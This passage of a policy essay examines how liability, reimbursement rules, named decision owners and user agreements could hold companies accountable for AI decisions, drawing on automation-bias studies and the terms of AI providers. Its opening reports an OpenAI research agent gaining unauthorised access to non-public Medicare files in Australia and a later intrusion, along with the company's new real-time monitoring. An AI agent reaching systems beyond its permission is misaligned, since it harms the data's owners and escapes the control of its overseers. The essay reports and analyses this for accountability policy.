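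In the third case, nobody outside the company noticed the harm. On 19 June 2026, Canberra time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the later events from documents that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of its agents' past activity. On 10 September it emailed an Australian government address for public tip-offs, where staff found the message the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard nine days later. OpenAI said that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records.

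Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he explains that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. This plausibly explains how a large company can fail to tell anyone in charge.

OpenAI has so far faced no legal penalty in Australia. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, OpenAI's agent broke no current Australian law, and police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including compulsory incident reporting, and is considering making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI system. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje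 dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the measures will be included in legislation planned for 2027, and that until then companies can choose whether to disclose such incidents.

Yet OpenAI changed its practice without paying anything or being convicted. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm if one uses the internet improperly. He said this let OpenAI alert the state of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours. This is the company's own account, given under pressure. If it is right, embarrassment and questioning cut the delay from nearly twelve weeks to two days but did not prevent the second intrusion.

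### Laws that make claims easier

Several new laws and proposals fix particular steps between harm and compensation. California's AB 316, which removed the "autonomous AI" defence, makes a case easier to prove but does not help a patient who never learns that the refusal was wrong.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive does more for people who sue. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The maker of a defective product is liable without proof of carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively hard to prove. These powers would help with the insurer's records, which were an obstacle for two of the five patients in the table.

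But the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, not purely financial loss. A patient who paid for treatment after a wrong refusal could not use it to get the money back, but one who went without treatment and became sicker might have a claim, mainly against the vendor that made the system.

US federal law against hacking fits AI agents poorly. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, and a company may not have known that its agent was breaking into anything. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to close this gap. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of the hacking law to anyone who knowingly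 runs an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know what their agent could do and failed to build reasonable safeguards.

The bill had not become law when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November. The firm adds that one large AI provider's contracts already shift responsibility for the AI's mistakes to business customers. Hawley's own modest prediction for the bill, in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, is that developers who knew they would be liable might "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their agents.

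The most useful part of the Act for control may be that it would let the federal and state attorneys general sue to block a developer or operator that commits or attempts a hacking offence. A court could then act before damages were assessed. The rest of the Act has the usual weakness of a negligence rule, since somebody must decide which safeguards were reasonable. The Act also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to an insurer's refusal letter.

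### The case for leaving precautions to the company

Supporters of company liability can accept most of this and still have the better argument. Their strongest point is that the company knows more than the court. The insurer has the error logs, the policies and the system itself, and it can test a change and measure the result within a week. A judge sees one patient's file, two years later. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should put the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply and let that party work out how. With an AI system, that party is nearly always a company.

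Strict liability suits this purpose because the company cannot avoid paying by following a list of approved precautions. If it finds a better precaution, it keeps the savings. It also has to consider how much it uses the system. Under a negligence rule, Shavell points out, an injurer who takes proper care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to do less of a dangerous activity. An insurer that pays for every wrong refusal might find that its system handles physiotherapy claims badly and return them to its staff, a change that a court would be unlikely to think of ordering.

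On this view, the calculation about review understates what liability can do, because it assumes that the remedy is a person reading letters. Under liability, nobody has to specify the remedy in advance. Suppose a programmer suggests an automatic check that each exclusion cited in a letter actually appears in the patient's policy. The check costs $2,000 a month and prevents 40 of the 100 wrong refusals, or $120,000 of harm. Again leaving aside the claims money the insurer would have kept, the check is worth buying if the insurer has to pay for at least 1.7% of the harm. At q = 2%, the check saves the insurer $2,400 a month, so the insurer buys it. Liability then prevents 40 wrong refusals a month without a reviewer or a list of approvals.

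This is a good argument. Even weak liability can control decisions when a cheap precaution exists, so it should not be dismissed as only a way to pay for harm afterwards. It fails when the precaution is more expensive. After the check, 60 wrong refusals remain, doing $180,000 of harm. Human review would prevent $108,000 of that and cost $40,000, but it would save the insurer money only if the insurer had to pay for more than about 37% of the harm. An insurer that pays for 2% would run the cheap check but not pay for human review.

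### Britain's rule on payment fraud

The argument therefore depends on getting q high enough, and Britain has tried this with banks. In *authorised push payment fraud*, a criminal tricks someone into sending money, perhaps by posing as their bank or as a builder with an unpaid invoice. Banks used to refuse many refunds because the customer had approved the payment. Since 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator has required payment firms to reimburse victims up to £85,000 a claim, usually within five business days. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. They can deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who were grossly negligent or took part in the fraud.

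The rule fixes nearly every step in the earlier table. Victims usually notice that their savings have gone. They claim from their own bank without having to hire a lawyer or prove that the bank was careless. A defined event, a deceived customer's transfer, triggers the payment, rather than a breach of a general duty to run a safe bank.

The rule has worked well as compensation. The regulator reported that firms returned 86% of the money lost in cases covered by the rule in its first three months. It had put the industry-wide share for 2023, when arrangements were mostly voluntary, at 67%. The two figures don't cover quite the same cases, but both are far above the insurer's 22%.

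The evidence on prevention is weaker. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted 20% fewer cases in 2024 than in 2023, but losses fell by only 2%. The rule was in force for less than three months of that year, though banks knew it was coming and may have prepared early. In the first half of 2025, cases were 8% lower than a year before but losses were 12% higher, so the average loss per case rose. Without a comparable country that changed nothing else, it is hard to say how much of this the rule caused.

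At the end of the same month, October 2024, a change in the law also let banks hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer while they investigated it. So when liability gave banks a reason to stop payments, they also had more time to do it. This makes the British results even harder to credit to liability alone, but the combination is sensible to copy. The insurer's equivalent would be to pay automatically for every wrong refusal and to let staff hold a doubtful letter for three days.

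The rule does not make online platforms share the cost of these frauds, although according to UK Finance about 70% of them begin online, often on social media. A similar gap would matter for AI. The banks pay because they come last in the chain and are easy to find. It is less obvious that they can avoid the fraud most cheaply, which is the test Calabresi would apply.

### What companies do after a penalty

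Studies of other industries suggest that penalties change how companies behave, though often as much through inspections and publicity as through the money. Shimshack and Ward, in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds the following year. Almost all of the effect came through the regulator's reputation, as other mills learned that it was willing to fine. Warnings and other measures without a fine had no detectable effect.

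Publicity can strongly deter violations. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson studied press releases that the American workplace safety agency issued about employers with large penalties. After a press release, nearby workplaces in the same industry had 73% fewer violations, a reduction that would otherwise have taken about 210 inspections. A single patient's quiet settlement with an insurer lacks both the publicity and the effect on reputation.

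*What Works?* (2016), a systematic review by Schell-Busey and colleagues, is less encouraging about penalties used alone. It found that corporate offending fell most consistently where authorities combined several measures, and that regular inspections showed some promise. The underlying studies vary a good deal in quality, and none of the three works concerns AI.

Liability can also change conduct without improving it. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) examined the treatment of American service members, who could not sue over care in military hospitals. Doctors there treated them about 5% less intensively than patients who could sue, with no measurable harm to their health. The extra care prompted by the threat of lawsuits seems to have protected the doctors more than the patients. The insurer could likewise respond to lawsuits by writing longer refusal letters that hold up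 well in court, without making fewer wrong refusals.

Inspection would suit the insurer's problem better than waiting for patients to sue, because an inspector can find wrong refusals that patients don't notice. Suppose a regulator reads a random 200 of the 2,000 refusals each month, which at $20 a letter costs $4,000. About 10 of them are wrong, and inspectors as good as the insurer's own readers would find six. The regulator multiplies by ten and charges the insurer for 60 wrong refusals, or $180,000. This sets q at 60%. Review now costs the insurer $40,000 a month and reduces the charge by $108,000, so the insurer pays for the readers without being ordered to. The charge would have to be higher if wrong refusals also saved the insurer money on claims. It would also need to come out of the claims department's budget, because the head of claims decides whether anybody reads the letters.

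## Assigning a decision to a named person

A charge on the claims department's budget gives the head of claims a reason to have refusal letters read, but it doesn't settle who reads which ones. For that, the insurer needs *decision owners*, named people who each answer for a stated class of decisions and have the power to stop them.

### What the assignment has to contain

The insurer could appoint its medical director, Dr. Marsh, in either of these ways.

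| | Failing version | Passing version |
|---|---|---|
| Class of decisions | "AI-assisted claims decisions" | Every refusal on the ground that treatment was not medically necessary, about 240 a month |
| Power | "Oversees quality and fairness" | No such letter goes out until she releases it, and nobody else can release one she has held |
| Time | Not mentioned | 40 hours a month, and two working days for each letter |
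| Information | A list of claims to sign | The final letter, the policy and the doctor's note |
| Consequence | "Accountable to the board" | An outside doctor rereads 50 of her released letters a month and asks her about any wrong ones, and the results count in her appraisal |

The failing version gives Dr. Marsh more letters than she can read, though its full coverage sounds more impressive. At 10 minutes a letter, all 2,000 refusals take 333 hours a month, which is full-time work for two people. She has another job, so she will sign the list without reading every letter. The passing version gives her 240 letters, which take 40 hours a month, and the insurer has to find other owners for the remaining 1,760.

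If errors are spread evenly, 12 of her 240 letters are wrong. If she catches 60% of them, like the readers in the earlier calculation, she stops about seven and prevents roughly $21,600 of harm for $4,800 of reading time. The outside doctor's review of 50 letters costs another $1,000 and should include about one wrong letter that she missed. A sample of ten would usually contain none, and she would soon learn not to expect questions about her decisions.

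The power to veto a computer's decision can be worthless without enough time to use it. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes how the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people. The operators could veto the computer's solution, but they had ten seconds to do so, their displays were confusing, and they had received too little training.

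Dr. Marsh also needs power over the whole class of refusals. If she finds the same invented exclusion in three letters, she should be able to send every refusal of this kind back to staff until someone has fixed the system. Otherwise she will keep having to catch the same fault one letter at a time, and she will miss it four times in ten.

### Whether people check more when they have to answer

The 60% figure assumes that Dr. Marsh reads carefully. Psychologists have tested whether having to answer for a decision makes people more careful with automated advice, and the results are mixed.

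Much of the work uses a simple flight simulator. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that prompted them when something needed a response. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that it could fail and that the gauges were always right. Even so, those with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid. They also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. (They still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses against 84, so removing the aid would have been a poor remedy.)

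In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used this kind of simulator to test whether accountability would reduce such errors. They told students in different groups that they would have to justify their overall performance, the accuracy of their responses, their speed, or their tracking with the joystick. A control group did not have to justify anything. The students accountable for overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias, overlooking fewer events and following fewer wrong instructions. Those accountable for speed or tracking did not show the same improvement. Apparently, people pay more attention to whatever they expect to be asked about.

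Another experiment with students supports the same conclusion. In the 2017 study *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat task in which an automated aid helped them identify targets. Students made more errors when the aid was right 60% of the time than when it was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

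Professional pilots were harder to influence. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots used to highly automated cockpits. Imposing accountability on some of them had no significant effect on their performance. Every pilot who received a false warning of an engine fire shut the engine down, though other instruments contradicted the warning. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often against other instruments and made fewer errors.

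Mosier and colleagues' findings do not establish that feeling accountable matters and the formal arrangement doesn't, because the pilots' feelings were not assigned at random and they found the pattern only in a later analysis. Careful pilots may be more likely to say that they feel accountable. Airline pilots also answer to licensing authorities and employers, and they risk their own lives when they fly, so an interview after a simulator session may have added very little to their sense of accountability. Dr. Marsh's medical training may also make her feel accountable already, but a wrong letter would not put her own life at risk.

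An expected interview can also change behaviour without improving the result. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, had 40 people play a simulation with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, while the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in how much they shared with the partner and in the player's and partner's individual scores, but not significantly in the combined score.

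*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), the experiment closest to the insurer's problem, tested a reminder of the kind that companies often put on a screen. In it, 93 people, mostly psychology students, played recruiters. For each of two jobs, they picked five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated everyone. Each set of ratings contained three planted errors. Two applicants scored too high although they lacked an essential requirement, and a third scored too low because the system had not recognised an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the more detailed pages.

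All participants received basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems make errors and that checking was essential. Another read that European data protection law required them to verify the assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

| Average per participant | Basic instructions | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
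|---|---|---|---|
| Most detailed applicant pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Most detailed applicant pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Right applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The reminder of responsibility made people say they felt more responsible, but it did not significantly increase their checking. The warning about errors increased checking on some measures. Neither instruction significantly improved people's choices, although those who checked more tended to choose better. The task was probably too easy to show much, since every group averaged more than four out of five.

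The study was also too small to rule out a useful effect. For the first job, it estimated that the reminder changed the number of detailed pages opened by somewhere between about four fewer and about eight more, and eight more would nearly double the checking. But the study does show that an employer shouldn't count on a reminder. A specific warning seems a better use of the same screen space, so the insurer should tell Dr. Marsh that its system sometimes cites exclusions from other people's policies.

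Adding colleagues is not an obvious substitute for naming one person. Kupfer and colleagues cite an earlier flight simulation in which crews of two were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Cummings recommends involving as few people as possible in a decision, because people tend to make less effort in groups. She also suspects operators may treat the computer as another member of the group. If so, Dr. Marsh may already feel that she is sharing the work with the computer.

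### Who asks, and what they ask about

Some of the disagreement between these experiments may come from the kind of accountability they used. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), most of which concerned judgments made without any automation. They concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. It is most likely to do so when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone who

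- has views they don't know,
- is interested in accuracy,
- is interested in how they reached the judgment rather than in a particular outcome,
- is reasonably well informed, and
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

People who know what the questioner wants to hear tend to move towards that view, which takes less thought. When they learn only afterwards that they must explain a decision, they tend to defend it. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note that greater accountability often produces more effort and better decisions, but also that anticipating a third party's preferences can make decisions worse.

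In the passing version, an outside doctor questions Dr. Marsh because everyone in the building knows that the head of claims, though well informed and fully entitled to ask, would like to pay less. Wilkins points out that it is hard to keep a questioner's views unknown, since people in real workplaces usually know the manager they answer to. Changing the outside doctor every few months would help a little.

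Lerner and Tetlock's third point has caused the most argument. People can be held accountable for how they decided (*process accountability*) or for the result (*outcome accountability*). Early experiments favoured process accountability. In one by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992), students who had already invested in a failing product were less inclined to invest more if they expected to be judged on how they decided rather than on how the product did. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates (1996) found that outcome accountability made people's probability judgments more erratic, while process accountability improved some aspects of them. The usual explanation is that outcome accountability makes people anxious and defensive about a bad result without helping them do better.

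In a forecasting tournament described in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be accountable for their process, their outcomes, both or neither. Over ten months, the accountable forecasters were more accurate than the others. Those accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those accountable for process, and this gap grew over time. However, forecasters accountable for process shared knowledge that was more useful to other people. Those accountable for both had some of each advantage.

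The length of the tournament probably explains much of the difference. A student who makes one judgment in a laboratory cannot learn from the result, but a forecaster who receives scores for ten months can find out which habits work. The insurer is more like the tournament, provided Dr. Marsh sees her results. If she learned about errors only from patients who made a claim, she would hear about five in every hundred and could believe for months that she was nearly perfect.

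The outside doctor should therefore check whether the letter was right and whether the person who released it first compared the exclusion with the policy. A letter can be correct by luck, and if that person is skipping the comparison, the outside doctor will find out before a patient suffers.

### Two laws that name people

Financial law already names responsible individuals on a large scale. Britain created its Senior Managers and Certification Regime in response to the 2008 banking crisis, after which regulators struggled to connect the failure of large banks to particular executives. The regime has covered banks since March 2016, insurers since December 2018 and most other financial firms since December 2019.

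A senior manager needs a regulator's approval and must have a written statement of his or her responsibilities. Banks and larger insurers must also keep a map of how these statements fit together, so that gaps and overlaps are visible. If the firm breaks the rules in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager only if it proves that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Below this level, the firm must certify each year that employees who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs. These employees include people who approve the use of trading algorithms, so this requirement comes close to naming an owner for an automated system's decisions.

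Regulators have penalised very few senior managers under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The next prominent case involved software at TSB, a British bank. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, which failed and left many of them without proper access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank got enough assurance that its main supplier was ready.

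Abarca's fine was about a six-hundredth of the bank's and came five years after the failure, but his case shows the regime working as designed. He was responsible for a stated area, and the regulator could ask what he had done to check a particular supplier before a particular date. If he had only had a general duty to run a reliable bank, he might have said his colleagues were responsible.

When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, around 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. The firms were answering their own regulator, which makes their opinion weaker evidence. The evaluation also had no comparison group of similar firms outside the regime. The regime may well have made managers ask more questions and keep better records, but it is much harder to know whether customers suffered fewer bad decisions.

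The American law is narrower and requires named people to sign for a particular document. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to each sign a certificate in every quarterly and annual report. They certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that its financial statements fairly present the company's condition. They also take responsibility for the internal controls that bring information to them, and confirm that they have recently evaluated those controls and told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud involving management.

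As a control on decisions, this has two advantages over the British rule: the officers sign before publication, and they sign for the report that investors will read. But the certificate covers only what they know. A separate section of the Act makes a knowingly false certification a crime, with up to 20 years in prison if it is wilful. The first chief executive tried on this charge was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by billions of dollars. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Scrushy said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

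Criminal cases of this kind have remained rare. The Securities and Exchange Commission brings civil charges for false certification more often, usually as part of a larger fraud case.

The evaluations are not very encouraging. Shortly before the Act, the Commission had ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem (2007) examined how investors reacted and concluded that certification made no real difference to them, apparently because they already knew which companies had unreliable accounts. Beverly Hirtle (2006) found that investors reacted more favourably to certification by banks, whose accounts are harder for outsiders to judge.

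Companies' conduct may have shifted more than it improved. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that after the Act, companies relied less on accounting estimates to raise their reported profits and more on real business choices, such as cutting research spending or giving discounts at the end of a quarter. An officer can truthfully certify the resulting figures. The Act introduced many other reforms at the same time, so nobody can attribute the shift to the signatures alone. Still, the insurer should expect something similar. If Dr. Marsh answers only for refusals, the system's managers may start sending patients repeated requests for more documents, which she never sees.

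Naming a person after the harm is also different from assigning them the decision beforehand. On 1 June 2026 the Florida Attorney General (2026) sued five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company knowingly released and aggressively marketed ChatGPT while hiding serious risks. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the complaint has ten counts, including negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks up to $10,000 for each violation, plus damages and court orders.

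Filing a suit does not prove these allegations. A chief executive can plausibly be held responsible for the decision to release a product, since he can delay the release and demand the safety evidence first. He is poorly placed to answer for any single chatbot reply, because he will never see it. If the suit makes other chief executives more careful, they will probably be more careful about releases.

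### When the named person absorbs the blame

The most serious objection to naming people is that it may shield everyone else from blame. Elish develops this objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and she argues that blaming the human operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it in much the same way.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water, but a light in the control room suggested that it was closed. The light showed only that the valve had been signaled to close. The misled operators reduced the flow of emergency water, and much of the early blame went to them instead of the panel's designers.

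A harder case came in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, could have braked but had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board named her distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators. Uber had earlier cut the operators in each car from two to one. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

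Vasquez's assignment was unsound, even though she was responsible for only one car, could see the road, could stop the car and faced a severe consequence if she failed. Her employer had her spend hours watching a machine that usually needed no help, which people are bad at, and did little to make sure she kept watching. She was guilty, but anyone who sets up such a job should also have to answer for whether a normal person can do it.

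*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of automation bias, which helps in deciding when blame is fair. In *weak* automation bias, a person follows the system without consulting contrary evidence that is readily accessible. In *strong* automation bias, the person knows about that evidence and follows the system anyway. The weak kind is plausibly connected with negligence, but only because the evidence was easy to consult. If Dr. Marsh has the letter and the policy on her screen and 10 minutes to compare them, it is reasonable to ask why she didn't. But if she has only a list of claim numbers, she has no such evidence to neglect.

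Even a fair assignment can make the named person too cautious. If the insurer penalises Dr. Marsh for each wrong refusal she releases but never for holding a correct one, her safest course is to hold all 240 letters, including the 228 correct ones. The insurer would then pay claims it does not owe or leave patients waiting for an answer, and would soon take away her power to hold letters. The outside doctor should therefore reread some of the letters she held as well as some she released.

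Punishment can also discourage people from reporting problems. If Dr. Marsh reports a pattern of invented exclusions and the insurer first asks how many she let through, the next decision owner will keep quiet about similar ones. Aviation safety agencies have long protected people who promptly report many kinds of honest mistake. The insurer could do the same for errors Dr. Marsh reports herself, and penalize her only for concealing errors or releasing letters without reading them.

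Scapegoating is hard to prevent with good wording, because it happens after the harm, when the company is trying to escape blame. The best protection is to make named people answer for the earlier choices too, so that others remain accountable if the company dismisses Dr. Marsh. The head of claims answers for using the system for refusals and for how many letters each reader gets, and the head of IT answers for whether a held letter stays held. If Dr. Marsh asks for more time or a repair and one of them refuses, the refusal is recorded and that person answers for the errors the change would have prevented.

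Assigning a decision to a named person avoids creating a moral crumple zone if she is blamed only for what she had the power, time and information to prevent, and if she can hand the work back when she lacks any of these. Senior people meet this test more easily because they can change their working conditions. Junior people meet it only if someone senior has to respond to their objections.

Dr. Marsh's record is a fair check on whether she controls the refusals. In six months she receives about 1,440 letters, about 72 of them wrong. If she has held none of them, or if the letters she held went out anyway, the insurer has made her take the blame for these refusals without letting her stop them.

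## Checking whether the user's agreement covers the decision

If Dr. Marsh misses a wrong refusal, the insurer can still point to the patient's agreement. At enrolment, every policyholder clicked to accept a clause that reads "we may use automated tools to assess claims". The insurer wants to treat that click as permission for each of the 2,000 refusals its system sends every month, including the 100 wrong ones.

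### Three questions

To test this, take one decision and compare it with what the person agreed to:

1. Did the person know of this item?
2. Could they refuse it and keep the rest?
3. Did the item exist when they agreed?

The *item* is the decision in dispute, here the letter that refuses physiotherapy by citing an exclusion the policy does not contain. Suppose a policyholder called Nadia enrolled in January and received this letter in July. If she read the clause, she knew that the insurer might use software on her claims, but not that the software would refuse one or cite an exclusion from someone else's policy. The word "assess" in the clause could just as well mean that software sorts claims for a clerk to decide. Nadia could not reject the clause and still get the insurance, and she accepted it six months before the letter was written.

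Each of these failures needs a different fix. A plainer notice would help Nadia understand what she was agreeing to, and a separate checkbox would give her more choice about what to refuse. But she could not have learned from any wording in January what the July letter would contain.

If an agreement fails these questions, it doesn't control the decision, so the insurer needs something else that does. The agreement can still be fair and valid. Bus passengers, for example, accept a ride without agreeing to each turn the driver takes.

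### Whether people read the terms

Hardly any customers read the agreement, though companies can reply that they had the chance to. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Opening a licence online takes almost no effort, so Bakos and colleagues conclude that the effort of reading and understanding it is what deters people.

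Browsing records show what people opened, but not what they understood or would have refused. They also don't identify customers who already knew the company's terms or who read the licence later, while installing the program. The visits took place in 2007, when software mostly did what its buyer told it to.

Making the terms more prominent does not seem to help much. *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) also used records of software shoppers' clicks, and found that prominence had little effect on how many people read a licence. Those who did read one were equally likely to buy the product however one-sided the licence was. The click records don't show why, but some readers may have missed the harsh terms, and others may have decided that the product was worth accepting them.

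Two experiments went further by including terms that nobody should accept. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2018), 543 students signed up for NameDrop, an invented social network. Its terms of service allowed it to share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and required them to hand over a first-born child as payment. The students overlooked these clauses 98% of the time. *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 to 86, this time asking for a kidney or other "redundant organ".

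| | Students | Adults over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to the privacy policy without opening it | 74% | 77.6% |
| Average time on the privacy policy, if opened | 73 seconds | about 70 seconds |
| Average time on the terms of service | 51 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Accepted the terms of service | 93% | 83.4% |

The terms of service would have taken at least 15 minutes to read. Half the students spent 14 seconds or less on them, so the averages overstate how long a typical student spent. By contrast, in a survey that Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite, 65% of people over 50 said they read privacy policies.

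The participants had little at stake, though. The older adults thought they were trying out a site before its launch, and knew they could delete their accounts afterwards. Anyone who noticed the demand for a kidney could reasonably have assumed that no court would enforce it. People may also read more carefully when they choose health insurance than when they join a social network, but none of these studies tested that.

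Some evidence suggests that people will read a short text if it is already in front of them. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe an experiment by Nili Steinfeld in which almost 80% of 64 participants ticked a box without opening the linked policy. Another group was shown the 451-word policy and spent nearly a minute on it. That is about half the time needed to read it, a far larger share than 14 seconds spent on terms that take about 16 minutes to read.

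### Why reading would not be enough

Even if Nadia had read every word of the terms in January, she would not have learned about the letter, because the insurer set the terms before its system produced the letter.

In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) call a similar difficulty the *scope problem*. In one of their examples, a voice actor records speech for a system that will narrate audiobooks, but the same model could later make the actor's voice endorse a politician or give financial advice. The actor agreed to a use of the recordings, but could not have considered everything the model might say. Their paper is about personal data, but the reasoning applies at least as well to AI agents, whose actions depend on instructions and situations that don't exist yet when the user accepts the terms.

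All contracts leave something open. A customer who hires a removal firm does not know whether the movers will damage anything, but she knows that they will carry boxes, and she can picture most of what might go wrong. By contrast, an agent with access to her email and bank card might write to her employer, buy things or delete her files while carrying out an ordinary request.

The law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent to buy two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium dog food". The agent orders 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. A user who knew all of the agent's terms could still be surprised by this order.

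### What AI providers make users responsible for

The providers acknowledge in their terms that such surprises happen, and make the user responsible for them. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, include a section on "dots" (OpenAI's name for a kind of autonomous agent) and related features. The section reads: "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." Users are also responsible for purchases and must provide suitable oversight, which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agents do.

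Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for "all Actions", meaning anything the service does on the user's behalf. The user also acknowledges that actions "may not be error free or operate as you intended", and that nobody should rely on them without independently confirming their accuracy. Anthropic limits its total liability to $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is greater.

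A user can check a written answer before relying on it, but checking an email after an agent has sent it won't bring it back. A duty to review actions helps only if the product pauses before it acts, as some agents do by prompting the user each time.

Users may never have clicked to accept the terms that now apply. *Apps Used At Own Risk*, a page from the contract-monitoring service ConductAtlas, has a change log that dates OpenAI's rules on dots to 30 September 2026, so someone who signed up that spring could not have read them at the time. Under Anthropic's terms, a customer who keeps using the service after the company posts new terms has agreed to them, and the company can also change the service itself without notice. A user may therefore have given consent before the service could take a particular action and before the terms set out who is responsible for it.

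These terms are typical. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat as of November 2025, from the position of an EU customer. Two people coded each provider's documents using 59 questions, then settled their disagreements. All six providers could change the service without notice, and none gave any assurance of accuracy or clearly described what the service would do. Pandit and colleagues object that users are solely responsible for outputs although they have no information about how the model works and no control over it. The study covers only what the contracts contain, not how often providers rely on these clauses or whether a European court would uphold them.

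### The terms for business customers

OpenAI's terms fit Dickinson Wright's description of a provider that makes business customers answer for the AI's mistakes. In the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for evaluating whether they are accurate and appropriate. OpenAI's *Business terms* contain almost the same wording. The Services Agreement also limits each side's liability, with some exceptions, to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months.

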